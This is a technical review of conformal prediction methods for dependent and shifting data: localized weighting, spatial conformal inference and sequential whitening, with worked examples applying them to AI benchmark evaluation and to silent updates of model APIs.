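Results from deployed systems have a natural order in time, but they are often not stationary. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, conclude that split conformal prediction is nearly valid for stationary, weakly dependent data and that changes in distribution are the main problem. In their example, a website's traffic permanently triples after a viral video, so errors from the previous eleven months no longer indicate how far off the forecasts will be. A sudden influx of users with harder requests would have the same effect on forecasts of an AI model's score.

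*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers also update model weights, safety policies and infrastructure behind an unchanged address. Its example of a change without a new version is GPT-4, whose share of code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study behind those figures explicitly compared different versions. The figures still show a change in the distribution of results, but they are poor evidence of silent updates.

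Chauvin and colleagues provide better evidence. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged a change when the average probabilities in two successive 24-hour windows differed far more than usual for that service. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 service-years of monitoring, or 0.86 per service per year. Rates ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 services to 2.2 at the provider Fireworks. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may not have affected accuracy.

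At the average rate, a 200-day calibration period has a 38% chance of containing at least one update. Over any realistic period, an evaluator has to treat a new version as a break in the sequence. The sequence might be stationary over many decades if updates kept arriving at random with effects of similar size, and each version would then act as a cluster. However, a version would last about 14 months on average, so reducing t/n to 2% would take 58 years of data.

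*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists silent provider updates and changes in users' inputs as separate kinds of failure and estimates that either can take from a day to several weeks to detect. Likelihood-ratio weights can help only with changes in users' inputs.

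## Localized intervals that weight by similarity

Old results can be a poor guide to new ones when the model has been updated or the subject is different. For example, errors on arithmetic questions do not show how wide an interval for a legal question should be. Localized methods therefore give more weight to calibration cases that are more similar to the new case. A function called the localizer sets these weights. A common choice is exp(−distance/h), where a smaller bandwidth h concentrates the weight on closer cases.

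*Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) and *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) present methods for general data that keep exact marginal coverage. *Valid Model-Free Spatial Prediction* (Mao, Martin and Reich, 2022) and *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) present methods for measurements at points on a map, where neighbouring results depend on one another. The localized intervals in these two spatial papers have only approximate guarantees.

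| Method | Input that defines similarity | Weights | Guarantee for a 90% interval | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan | Features of the new case | Localizer centred on the new case, with an adjusted quantile level | At least 90% marginal coverage at any sample size | Independent cases from one distribution |
| Hore and Barber | A random point near those features | Localizer centred on the random point | The same, plus approximate coverage within regions | Independent cases from one distribution |
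| Mao and colleagues | Location | Equal for the nearest points, or falling with distance | Approaches 90% at a fixed location, with an error that depends on the number of neighbours | Data growing dense around the target, locally independent noise |
| Jiang and Xie | Errors at neighbouring locations | Learned by quantile regression | Approaches 90% as the data set grows | Stationary and mixing errors, an accurate predictor, no dominant weight |

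### Why plain similarity weights lose the guarantee

The simplest localized interval replaces the equal masses of ordinary conformal prediction with masses proportional to the localizer. The new case has a similarity of 1 to itself, and its mass is placed at infinity, as before. These unequal masses misstate the chances, because each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Weights for covariate shift look similar, but they correct for a known difference between the calibration cases and the new one, and there is no such difference here.

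The loss of coverage can be large. Suppose half of a very large calibration set consists of general topics, and the other half is split equally among ten specialist fields. Forecasts of the model's accuracy are off by less than 5 points on every general topic and by more than 5 points on every specialist topic. Under the localizer, general topics are similar to all topics, but specialist topics are similar only to general topics and to others in their own field.

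For a new specialist topic, general topics then hold 50/55, or 91%, of the weight. The 90% quantile is a general topic's error, so the interval is too narrow and always misses. For a new general topic, half the weight is on specialist errors, so the interval is wide and always covers. Overall coverage is 50%. With 90 specialist fields, each still a tenth the size of the general group, it would be 10%. The example follows a construction by Guan, who proves that coverage can be arbitrarily low.

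Plain weights can also give too much coverage. If the similarities of all calibration cases to the new case add up to less than 9, more than 10% of the mass is at infinity, so the 90% interval is infinite.

Hore and Barber explain the failure by showing that the threshold's guarantee applies to a case drawn from the population with probability proportional to its similarity to the new case. The threshold covers this drawn case at least 90% of the time, but not necessarily the new case itself. In the example, 91% of the cases drawn this way for a specialist topic are general topics, and the interval has the right width for those.

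### Guan's adjusted level

Guan keeps the localizer centred on the new case but changes the quantile level. For each possible outcome of the new case, the method does the following:

1. Pick a trial level, say 95%.
2. Let each of the n + 1 cases in turn play the part of the new case. Centre the localizer on it, compute the weighted quantile at the trial level and check whether the case's own nonconformity value is at or below it.
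3. Find the smallest level at which at least 90% of the cases pass.
4. Include the outcome in the interval if the actual new case passes at that level.

Each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new case passes equals the share of cases that pass, which the method sets to at least 90%. Trying every outcome separately would be slow, but Guan gives an algorithm for split conformal prediction whose running time grows as n log n once the similarities are known.

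In the example, general topics always pass at high levels. For a specialist topic, general errors take up the lowest 10/11 of the weight, so a level a reaches the share 11a − 10 of the errors in its own field. The adjusted level solves

0.5 + 0.5 × (11a − 10) = 0.9

which gives a = 98.2%. The intervals now cover 80% of specialist topics and all general ones, or 90% overall. Marginal coverage is back, but specialist topics still get less than 90%. The higher level also needs more data: for a finite interval, the similarities to the new case must now add up to at least 54 instead of 9.

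Guan assumes independent cases, but the argument requires only exchangeability. Hore and Barber show that Guan's method is a form of full conformal prediction with a different nonconformity function. Its guarantee therefore applies, as in ordinary conformal prediction, to random new items from the suite's 50 topics but not to items from a new topic.

Guan tested localization in simulations with 1,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and a 95% target. When the spread of the errors grew with the square root of a feature's distance from zero, localization cut the average width of the finite intervals from 4.26 to 3.15, and about 1% of the intervals were infinite. When the spread was constant, the average width was 3.81 without localization and 3.86 with it. The bandwidth matters a good deal, since 29% of the intervals were infinite at the smallest bandwidth Guan tried on the errors with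 varying spread.

Guan recommends using the training data to choose a bandwidth that keeps intervals short and stable and limits the share that are infinite. On two public data sets about Facebook comments, localizing this way reduced the average width of finite intervals by about 40% compared with plain absolute errors. Intervals built from estimated quantiles, which already adapt to each case, gained practically nothing from localization.

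### Hore and Barber's random centre

Hore and Barber restore coverage by moving the centre of the localizer:

1. Draw a random point near the new case's features, for example uniformly within a distance h. Hore and Barber call it a synthetic prototype.
2. Weight every case, including the new one, by the probability density with which its features would have produced that prototype.
3. Put the new case's mass at infinity and take the ordinary 90% quantile.

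Each weight is the correct probability that its case is the new one. In Barber and Tibshirani's framework, an observer sees the cases without their order. Here the observer also sees the prototype, so this probability is proportional to how likely the case would have been to produce that prototype. The proof for likelihood-ratio weights then applies without change.

In the example, suppose a specialist topic draws either its own field or the general group as its prototype, each with probability ½, and a general topic draws any of the 11 groups with equal probability. The interval covers 72% of specialist topics that draw their own field and 88% of those that draw the general group, for an average of 80%. General topics are always covered, so marginal coverage is again 90%.

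The drawback is that the interval depends on a random draw as well as the data, so two evaluators with the same calibration set and new item can report different intervals.

In return, Hore and Barber can prove something about local coverage at a finite sample size, for which no assumption-free result is known for Guan's method. Take all new cases whose features lie within a distance r of some point, and let the localizer give equal weight within a distance h and none beyond. If the features are spread evenly over this region and have d dimensions, coverage within it is at least

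90% − [1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d]

The subtracted term is the share of the region that lies within 2h of its edge, where cases outside the region can influence the threshold. When h is a twentieth of r, this can lower coverage by up to 10 percentage points in one dimension, 19 in two and 65 in ten. A smaller h reduces the possible loss but leaves fewer calibration cases near enough to use. Coverage also holds approximately when the mix of inputs changes in an unknown way, as long as the change is smooth enough relative to the bandwidth.

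*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) puts a rate on this trade-off. Under smoothness conditions, the error in conditional coverage is of the order of

√(log n / (n hᵈ)) + h

The square root is the sampling error from about n hᵈ nearby cases, and h is the error from treating nearby cases as identical to the new one. The best bandwidth and the error both shrink roughly as n^(−1/(d + 2)), so halving the error takes about 8 times as much data in one dimension, 16 times in two and 4,096 times in ten.

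### Measurements that fill in around a location

If an analyst picks all the measurement sites at random, including the new one, the results are exchangeable even though they depend on each other, as are the shuffled items of the suite. Mao and colleagues can then use ordinary conformal prediction.

For one fixed target site, they calibrate on the m nearest measurements instead. They assume that each result combines a component that varies smoothly over the map with noise that is independent between sites, at least at short distances. As measurements become denser around the target, the m nearest get closer to it, and the smooth component becomes practically the same at all of these sites and the target. Their results then differ only in the independent noise, which makes them nearly exchangeable. In the limit, coverage at the target differs from 90% by at most an amount of order 1/m.

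That theorem applies to equal weights on the m nearest points. In practice, Mao and colleagues prefer a smoothed version with weights of exp(−distance²/2η²), where η is the bandwidth. They tested it on eight kinds of simulated map with a 90% coverage target. Coverage ranged from 87.8% to 89.6% with a grid of 400 points, and from 89.1% to 91.0% with 1,600 points on the same area, as the theory would suggest for denser data.

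They also predicted the height of forest canopy at 10,000 test sites from a data set of 1.7 million measurements. Their intervals were 2.87 wide on average and covered 87.9% of the true heights. Kriging, the standard spatial method, predicts each value from its neighbours, here assuming normal errors and the same correlation pattern everywhere. Its intervals were 5.44 wide and covered 96.6%. Kriging's misses were concentrated in areas of uneven canopy, while the local method's were spread evenly over the map.

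Generating more and more variants of one question could reproduce this filling-in on a benchmark. The theory requires a continuous distribution, so the results would still have to be continuous quantities, such as success rates over many attempts. Mao and colleagues leave right-or-wrong outcomes to future work.

### Jiang and Xie's learned weights

Jiang and Xie let the data determine which calibration errors are relevant. The approach resembles KOWCPI, the time-series method that looks for earlier runs of similar errors, but with neighbours on a map in place of the latest results:

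1. Fit a predictor on the training set, and compute its signed errors (outcome minus forecast) on the calibration set.
2. For every calibration point, list the errors at its k nearest calibration points.
3. Train a quantile regression to predict the distribution of a point's error from the errors on its list.
4. For a new location, feed in the errors at its k nearest calibration points. As in KOWCPI, add the two quantiles that give the shortest 90% interval to the forecast.

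Step 3 uses a quantile random forest, which gives a calibration point more weight the more often the trees group that point with the new location. A distant calibration point can therefore affect the new location's interval if the errors around the two places follow a similar pattern. The weights put no mass at infinity, and the procedure has no final calibration step, so neither the ordinary nor the weighted rank argument applies.

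Jiang and Xie compared their method with four others on three simulated maps and on mobile-network measurements from users in New Mexico (24,983 observations) and Georgia (28,587). All intervals had a 90% target:

| Weights | Simulation 1: coverage, width | Simulation 2: coverage, width | Simulation 3: coverage, width | New Mexico: coverage, width | Georgia: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
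| Learned from neighbouring errors | 92.0%, 1.44 | 90.4%, 0.64 | 91.3%, 0.97 | 92.6%, 211.3 | 90.6%, 130.8 |
| Equal, nearest points only | 88.5%, 1.83 | 89.2%, 0.75 | 86.2%, 1.12 | 88.4%, 272.2 | 88.6%, 166.3 |
| Equal, all points | 89.4%, 1.92 | 89.7%, 0.77 | 89.6%, 1.30 | 90.1%, 295.9 | 89.2%, 167.3 |
| By distance on the map | 90.6%, 1.64 | 88.2%, 0.73 | 89.1%, 1.07 | 89.8%, 276.8 | 89.6%, 167.8 |
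| By similarity of features | 89.6%, 1.92 | 94.1%, 0.78 | 91.8%, 1.43 | 89.7%, 266.4 | 89.3%, 166.7 |

The learned weights gave the narrowest intervals in every test, about 21% narrower than the next best on both sets of mobile data, with coverage above the target. Jiang and Xie also divided each area into a grid of 100 squares and found that the learned weights gave more even coverage across the map.

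The last row is meant to represent Guan's method, but Jiang and Xie's formula for it leaves out the adjusted level. This omission may be why its coverage reached 94.1% in one simulation, so the comparison may understate how well the complete method works.

All the tests split the data at random, so every test point had calibration points around it. The results are good evidence that neighbouring errors help narrow an interval, but they don't show how the method would perform in a region without measurements or on a benchmark topic without calibration items.

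### Spatial mixing and the preprint's bound

Jiang and Xie also prove a bound on the coverage gap that does not require exchangeability. A map has no past or future, so spatial mixing compares the results in two regions that are at least a distance a apart. Larger regions contain more results through which they can be related, so the definition limits each region's size to b and lets the coefficient grow with b. Jiang and Xie require it to be at most α₁(a) × g(b), where α₁ goes to zero with distance and g allows for size. Their full set of assumptions is:

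- *Weight decay.* The largest weight, w, shrinks faster than n^(−(1 + γ)/2) for some γ above 0. Equal weights of 1/n satisfy this for any γ below 1. A fixed number of neighbours, such as 20, does not, because each keeps a weight of 1/20 however large n gets.
- *Estimation error.* The predictor is close to the true regression function. A number δ bounds its distance from that function at the new location and, with equal weights, its root-mean-square distance on the calibration set.
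- *Stationarity.* The true errors have the same joint distribution after any shift of all locations. Their distribution function also has no jumps and a slope of at most L.
- *Spatial mixing.* The average of α₁² over pairs of random locations is at most M/n², where M is a constant.

Under these assumptions, they give the bound

coverage gap ≤ 4Lδ + 6w n^((1 + γ)/2) + (4 + 2M + 4√M g(b)) × n^(−2γ/3) × (log₂ n + 2)^(4/3)

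The first term comes from the predictor's error, the second from uneven weights, and the third from sampling error and dependence. If δ goes to zero, the whole bound does too, and Jiang and Xie conclude from this that coverage approaches 90%.

They do not evaluate the bound at realistic sample sizes. We can do so under the most favourable conditions, with a perfect predictor (δ = 0), no dependence (M = 0) and equal weights. The results for γ = 0.5 are our own calculation:

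| Calibration cases | Weight term | Sampling term | Bound on the coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 10.95 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 7.04 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 2.46 | 2.65 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

A coverage gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for 1,000 or 1,000,000 items. With 100 million items, it would guarantee only 9% coverage, and guaranteeing 85% would take more than two trillion. No choice of γ brings the bound below about 5.7 for 1,000 items or 1.1 for 1,000,000, both still above 1.

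The intervals can be good even when the bound is useless. The New Mexico test had about 10,000 calibration points, for which the bound is 7.6, but measured coverage was within 3 percentage points of the target. The evidence for the method at that size is therefore empirical.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem cannot explain why the learned weights gave narrower intervals. Its proof shows that the weighted distribution of calibration errors approaches the overall distribution of errors across the map. If that happens, the weighted quantiles end up the same as the unweighted ones, and localization makes no difference. The proof also treats the weights as fixed, although the forest learns them from the same errors.

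The theorem concerns coverage given the new location's features, but the proof drops this condition. Dropping it would be valid if the error were independent of the features. Features built from earlier outcomes are usually correlated with the next error, so *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* claims only marginal coverage for mixing data.

The published version seems to rest on a different guarantee. The preprint's abstract, last revised in February 2025, states finite-sample bounds on the conditional coverage gap. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version does not mention such bounds. It states finite-sample marginal coverage under spatial exchangeability, and conditional coverage only in the limit, under stationarity and mixing. It also describes the method as local quantile regression combined with conformal calibration, but the preprint's algorithm has no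 calibration step. If that step is ordinary split conformal prediction on separate data, marginal coverage follows from the rank argument, whatever weights the forest learns.

### Embeddings as a map of the benchmark

Benchmark items have no locations, but an evaluator can embed each question and use the distances between embeddings in any of the four methods. For the two methods with exact marginal coverage, a poor choice of distance makes the intervals wider or less well adapted but does not invalidate them. The spatial methods' guarantees, however, depend on how results vary and correlate across the embedding space.

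The suite conflicts with Jiang and Xie's mixing assumption. The calculation is our own, and it supposes that items on the same topic lie close together while topics lie far apart. Two random items share a topic with probability 19/999, or 0.019. With a correlation of 0.1, two items of the same topic are both right with a probability that exceeds the value under independence by 0.1 × 0.1875, which also happens to be 0.019. The mixing coefficient at short distances is therefore at least 0.019, and its mean square over random pairs is at least

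0.019 × 0.019² ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶

if we set g(b) to 1. The assumption requires this to be at most M/n², so M must be at least 6.7 for 1,000 items. That is possible for one benchmark, but M has to stay constant as the benchmark grows:

| Items | Topics × items per topic | Chance that two items share a topic | Smallest possible M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 × 20 | 0.019 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 500 × 20 | 0.0019 | 67 |
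| 10,000 | 50 × 200 | 0.020 | 700 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 × 20 | 0.000019 | 6,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 × 20,000 | 0.020 | 7,000,000 |

If the evaluator adds topics, the chance that two items share a topic falls as 1/n, but the assumption requires the mean square to fall as 1/n². If the evaluator adds items to the same 50 topics, the chance hardly changes. M grows without limit in both cases. Even with new topics, the bound rises from about 77 for 1,000 items to about 8,400 for 1,000,000.

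Jiang and Xie defend the assumption by arguing that a larger sample covers a larger area, so its points are further apart on average. But if the area grows in proportion to the number of points, the share of pairs within any fixed distance also falls only as 1/n. The assumption would hold only if the area grew roughly as n², which would make the points ever sparser. The theory of Mao and colleagues instead requires points to get ever denser around the target.

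A sharper proof could probably fix this part of the problem for benchmarks that grow by adding topics. The main step of Jiang and Xie's proof requires only the average mixing coefficient, not its mean square, to fall in proportion to 1/n, which it does when each new topic has 20 items. A sharper proof could not help a benchmark that keeps adding items to the same 50 topics, because its effective sample size can never exceed 500.

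Stationarity is harder to satisfy. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the error of a perfect forecast is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. Suppose a question's position in embedding space determines p. The errors then have the same distribution everywhere only if p is the same for every question, but in that case they take just two values, which violates the requirement that their distribution has no jumps. Right-or-wrong items therefore cannot satisfy both parts of the assumption.

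Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, which is a problem for every localized method. In 768 dimensions, 95% of pairs of random unit vectors are between 1.36 and 1.46 apart, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the rest. For features spread evenly in that many dimensions, keeping the possible loss in Hore and Barber's local guarantee below 5 points would require a bandwidth of about 1/30,000 of the region's radius. Almost no calibration item would lie that close to the prototype, so the interval would be infinite. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, because texts cluster by subject.

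Guan suggests measuring distance mainly along the few directions in which the size of the errors changes. Guan's experiments combine the difference in predicted error size with two feature-space distances, one along the directions that most affect the prediction and one along the rest. For a benchmark, an evaluator could train a model on separate results to predict how far off each forecast will be, and measure similarity by that number alone. Two questions with similar wording but very different difficulty would then be far apart. Measuring similarity in one dimension also requires far less data than using a full embedding.

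The weights can also depend on the forecasting model's internal state. In *Adaptive Multi-Scale Forecasting and Gate-Localized Conformal Prediction for Multivariate Nonstationary Time Series*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) forecast commodity markets with several models that look back over different periods. A small network learns how much to rely on each model at each moment. The method gives more weight to recent errors and to errors made when the network relied on the models in proportions similar to the current ones. They report narrower intervals with coverage close to the target.

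Their guarantee is approximate, with one error term for imperfect matches and another for the limited number of close matches. To limit the second error, they use unweighted calibration whenever the effective sample size falls below 100. On the suite, a localizer that gave weight only to items of the same topic would have an effective sample size of about 20, so calibration would always be unweighted. To reach 100, the localizer would have to draw on at least five topics. The effective sample size also treats the items as independent. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, note that strong localization often leaves a few closely correlated cases, which makes the threshold less stable than the number of cases suggests.

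## Localization when nearby items share an error

The calibration cases most similar to a new case usually predict its error best. In clustered data, their errors also tend to be similar to one another, probably because they share a cause. Suppose a localizer gives equal weight to the 20 calibration items of one topic and none to the rest of the suite. If their nonconformity values have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as seven independent items. Hore and Barber tuned the localizers in their experiments to an effective sample size of 50, using a formula for independent cases. In the suite, with the same correlation within each topic, 50 items from the two or three nearest topics would carry only about as much information as 18 independent items.

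A narrow localizer can also leave the threshold infinite. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the coverage and width of Hore and Barber's intervals can be from their correct values, given the calibration set actually drawn. The bounds assume independent cases, so they overstate how much information a narrow localizer can get from a cluster.

Sen and Saha look for a way to use nearby errors without relying on so few independent pieces of information. They work with spatial measurements, where a local condition shared by nearby measurements corresponds to a topic shared by benchmark items.

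### Two clusters and three calibration sets

Their first simulation has 100 measurements in two well-separated clusters, with the target in one of them. Errors depend strongly on each other within a cluster and hardly at all between clusters. Some measurements form the fitting set and the rest the calibration set, which lies in the target's cluster, in both clusters equally, or entirely in the distant one. Sen and Saha compare four methods on 20,000 data sets, with the true mean and covariance known:

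- Ordinary split conformal prediction uses the size of each error as its nonconformity value.
- The global method of Mao and colleagues first predicts each calibration error, and the target's, from the errors in the fitting set. It subtracts the prediction and divides by the prediction's standard deviation.
- Mao and colleagues' localized method does the same but gives more weight to calibration sites near the target.
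- Sequential whitening, the new method, also predicts errors from other calibration errors.

Sen and Saha abbreviate the localized method as LSCP. *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* uses the same abbreviation for Jiang and Xie's learned weights, which Sen and Saha did not test.

They measure stability by how much the interval's width varies from one data set to the next, relative to its mean, and divide this by the figure for ordinary conformal prediction on independent data. A ratio of 1 means that dependence adds no instability. The results, for a 90% target, follow this pattern:

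| Method | Calibration near the target | Calibration in both clusters | Calibration in the distant cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 90% coverage, wide, ratio near 2 | The same | Too little coverage, same width and ratio |
| Global | Like ordinary | About 90% coverage, much narrower, ratio nearer 1 | Too little coverage, narrower still, ratio near 2 |
| Localized, medium bandwidth | Too much coverage, wider than global | Too much coverage, wider than global | More coverage than global, but wider |
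| Localized, large bandwidth | Close to global | Close to global | Close to global, too little coverage |
| Whitening | About 90% coverage, narrow, ratio near 1 | The same | The same |

With a very small bandwidth, the localized intervals are infinite.

Redundancy alone does not reduce coverage when the calibration data share the target's cluster. A local condition that makes the target's error large also makes the calibration errors large, which raises the threshold. However, the interval's width then depends heavily on that one shared condition. A calibration set in the distant cluster reflects a different condition, so the target's error tends to rank above or below nearly all the calibration errors.

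The loss of coverage depends on the correlation between errors within a cluster. If errors are normal and a very large calibration set comes from a single distant cluster, a nominal 90% interval covers about 85% when the correlation is 0.5 and 89.7% when it is 0.1, as in the suite. If all errors in a cluster are identical, the interval covers only 50%, because the target's error is as likely as not to exceed the one error value in the calibration set.

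### Sequential whitening

An obvious remedy is to predict each calibration error from all the others and keep only the surprise. But the full set of calibration errors includes the one to be predicted, which would then predict itself perfectly. Sen and Saha avoid this by working through the calibration cases in sequence:

1. Fit the forecaster on the fitting set, and use its errors there to estimate a working covariance, which states how strongly errors at any two sites vary together. For flexible forecasters, compute these errors on cases that the forecaster did not train on.
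2. Put the calibration cases in any order that does not depend on their outcomes.
3. Predict each calibration error from the fitting errors and the calibration errors before it. Subtract the prediction and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Take the usual conformal quantile q of the absolute values that result.
5. Put the target last, and predict its error from all the fitting and calibration errors. The interval is the forecast plus this predicted error, plus or minus q times the prediction's standard deviation.

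Suppose there are no fitting errors to use, and that two calibration errors and the target's error each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The first calibration error is 2.0. Nothing precedes it, so its whitened value is also 2.0. The second is 1.5. The first error predicts 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the whitened value is 0.5/0.87, or 0.58. For the target, the two errors together predict 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The interval moves up by 1.17 and its half-width is 0.82q. (A real calibration set needs at least nine cases for q to be finite at 90%.)

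In principle, each prediction uses every earlier case, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases. Using only the 25 nearest earlier cases makes the time proportional to the number of cases. In Sen and Saha's tests, this changed the average width from 2.113 to 2.116, and changing the order of the calibration cases had an equally small effect.

### When coverage is exact

With m calibration cases, whitened intervals have coverage of exactly ⌈0.9(m + 1)⌉/(m + 1), wherever the sites lie, if the working covariance is correct up to an overall scale and the errors have a continuous elliptical distribution centred on zero. In an elliptical distribution, points of equal probability density form ellipsoids. Examples include the multivariate normal and the heavier-tailed multivariate t.

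In the proof, whitening with the correct covariance turns the ellipsoids into spheres. Swapping two axes of a sphere leaves it unchanged, so swapping two whitened errors leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The whitened errors are therefore exchangeable, and the rank argument applies.

If the covariance is wrong, Sen and Saha bound the loss using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the actual distribution of the whitened errors with an exchangeable one:

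|coverage − 90%| ≤ 1/(m + 1) + √(divergence/2)

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the working covariance understates every variance by the same factor, so that the 166 whitened calibration errors and the whitened target error each have variance 1.1 instead of 1. Then q grows to match, and coverage does not change. But if the reference distribution has variance 1, as in the paper's formula for normal errors, the bound allows coverage to fall by 45 percentage points. An evaluator also could not compute the bound without knowing the true covariance.

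### Width and stability at random sites

In the larger simulations, the methods had to estimate the covariance. Each of 500 data sets had 330 fitting sites, 166 calibration sites and five targets. With all sites placed at random, the errors are exchangeable, and every method had coverage between 89.5% and 92.2%. The methods differed in width and in the stability ratio, which the table gives in brackets for four of the nine settings:

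| Correlation between sites 0.1 apart, before local noise | Ordinary | Global | Localized | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.19 (2.33) | 1.75 (1.91) | 1.80 (1.89) | 1.66 (1.12) |
| 0.82 | 3.02 (2.25) | 2.01 (1.36) | 2.07 (1.47) | 1.93 (1.11) |
| 0.45 | 3.64 (1.54) | 2.55 (1.17) | 2.62 (1.12) | 2.43 (1.06) |
| 0.05 | 3.74 (1.07) | 3.37 (1.05) | 3.47 (1.08) | 3.24 (1.05) |

Over all nine settings, whitening gave intervals about 4% narrower than the global method, 7% narrower than the localized one and 35% narrower than ordinary conformal prediction. Most of the gain over ordinary conformal prediction therefore comes from predicting errors, which the global method already does. Whitening has a clearer advantage in stability when dependence is strong.

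Whitening also narrows intervals more, relative to the global method, when the most informative sites are in the calibration set. As Sen and Saha moved the 10, 20 and then 40 sites nearest each target from fitting to calibration, the global method's average width grew from 2.23 to 2.57. Whitening's stayed between 1.91 and 1.93 because it uses those sites either way.

### When calibration and target sites differ

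Four further designs test whether the methods still work when calibration sites are unlike the targets. In the first, the calibration sites surround one point and the targets are far from it. In the second, all calibration sites lie in one small, distant patch. The third removes every other site from the quarter of the map that contains the targets. In the fourth, correlation fades ten times faster in the targets' half of the map than in the other half. Each entry gives coverage and average width:

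| Design | Ordinary | Global | Localized | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered calibration | 90.3%, 3.21 | 90.6%, 2.04 | 92.3%, 2.18 | 90.4%, 1.93 |
| Distant patch | 91.4%, 3.34 | 85.0%, 1.90 | 90.7%, infinite | 90.8%, 1.86 |
| Empty quarter | 85.3%, 3.05 | 87.0%, 2.74 | 88.0%, 2.89 | 87.3%, 2.64 |
| Changing correlation | 86.6%, 3.39 | 87.6%, 2.39 | 90.2%, 2.59 | 87.8%, 2.29 |

The localized method's 90.7% coverage on the distant patch is misleading because a quarter of its intervals were infinite, and the finite ones covered only 87.6%. Sen and Saha had set the bandwidth by hand to limit this problem. When they chose it by validation on the calibration sites, as Mao and colleagues do, every interval on the distant patch was infinite, as were 76% of those in the clustered design. Closely packed sites predict one another well, so validation selects a very small bandwidth, which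 leaves no calibration sites within range of the target.

Ordinary conformal prediction had good coverage on the distant patch, but its intervals were 80% wider than whitening's. That coverage may be partly luck, because the forecaster had trained in the targets' region and could absorb some of that region's average error.

Localization was the best method only where correlation changed across the map. Whitening used one correlation pattern for the whole map, while the localized method relied mainly on sites in the same half of the map as the targets. Localizing helps when regions behave differently and each has enough calibration data. If neighbours only share an error, a covariance model can remove it, and localizing does not help.

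### A coverage check for each region

No method restored coverage in the empty quarter, so an analyst needs some warning of such failures. Sen and Saha's diagnostic takes a few extra measurements from the region, whitens each as if it were the target, and computes the root mean square, s, of the results. The predicted coverage is the probability that a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s is no larger than q. They also report the ratio 1.645s/q, which is above 1 when a 90% interval is likely to cover too little.

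The theory behind the check assumes that errors are normal and that whitening leaves them independent enough for q to stabilize. It does not require the working covariance to be correct. With 200 extra measurements per data set, the check predicted 88.6% coverage for whitening in the empty quarter, where actual coverage was 87.3%. For the changing correlation, it predicted 86.1%, and actual coverage was 87.8%.

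Sen and Saha also tried it on fine-particle air pollution at 723 monitors in the United States. With random splits, whitening covered 89.8% of the measurements, with intervals 4% narrower than the localized method's. When they held out whole states, its coverage fell to 87.9% and its advantage in width disappeared. They then used half the monitors in each held-out state to predict coverage for the other half, in the 19 regions with at least 16 monitors:

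| Regions | Average ratio | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with the lowest ratios | 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| 6 in the middle | 0.93 | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| 6 with the highest ratios | 1.38 | 76.9% | 74.4% |

Although coverage averaged 87.9%, the nominal 90% interval missed a quarter of the time in one group of states. Whitening did not prevent this, but the check detected it with as few as eight monitors per state.

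### Right-or-wrong items are not elliptical

Whitening's exact guarantee does not carry over to the individual items of a benchmark, because it requires errors that follow an elliptical distribution centred on zero, which is symmetric. If the forecast is 0.75 for every item, the errors are not symmetric, since a right answer has an error of 0.25 and a wrong one has an error of −0.75.

Two items from the same topic show the consequence. If their correlation is 0.1, the first item's whitened value has an absolute value of 0.58 when the answer is right and 1.73 when it is wrong. The second item's whitened value also depends on the first result, so its absolute value can be 0.52, 0.75, 1.57 or 1.80. The two values have different distributions even though the covariance is exactly right, so they are not exchangeable. Whitening removes their correlation but not every other form of dependence.

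Localization would help little. Twenty earlier results from a topic reduce the standard deviation of the next item's error by only 3.5%, and the 90% prediction set for that item would normally still be {right, wrong}.

Averages fit better because they are closer to normal, whether they are a topic's accuracy over 20 items or the mean of several people's ratings of an answer. Whitening might therefore suit a judge model's errors on several summaries of one document, provided the ratings take enough values. This is a conjecture, because Sen and Saha did not test whitening on evaluation data.

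### Estimating the covariance from other models

On a map, distance gives a simple formula for the covariance, but benchmark items have no such formula. One run of one model gives a single result per item, which is not enough to estimate the correlation for each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 items. An evaluator could instead look at how items' results vary together across many models.

There are often too few models to estimate the correlations between items well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) collected results from 102 models on 2,750 mathematics items. A covariance matrix estimated directly from 102 models has a rank of at most 101, so it cannot be used to whiten 2,750 items without further assumptions. Even if the models were independent, the estimated correlation between a single pair of items would have a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the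 suite's correlation within topics.

Larger collections of models exist. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used between 3,467 and 4,680 models to study five benchmarks. Four of these had fewer items than models, so estimating a full covariance matrix is at least possible. But many public models are variants of the same few base models, so there are fewer independent observations than models.

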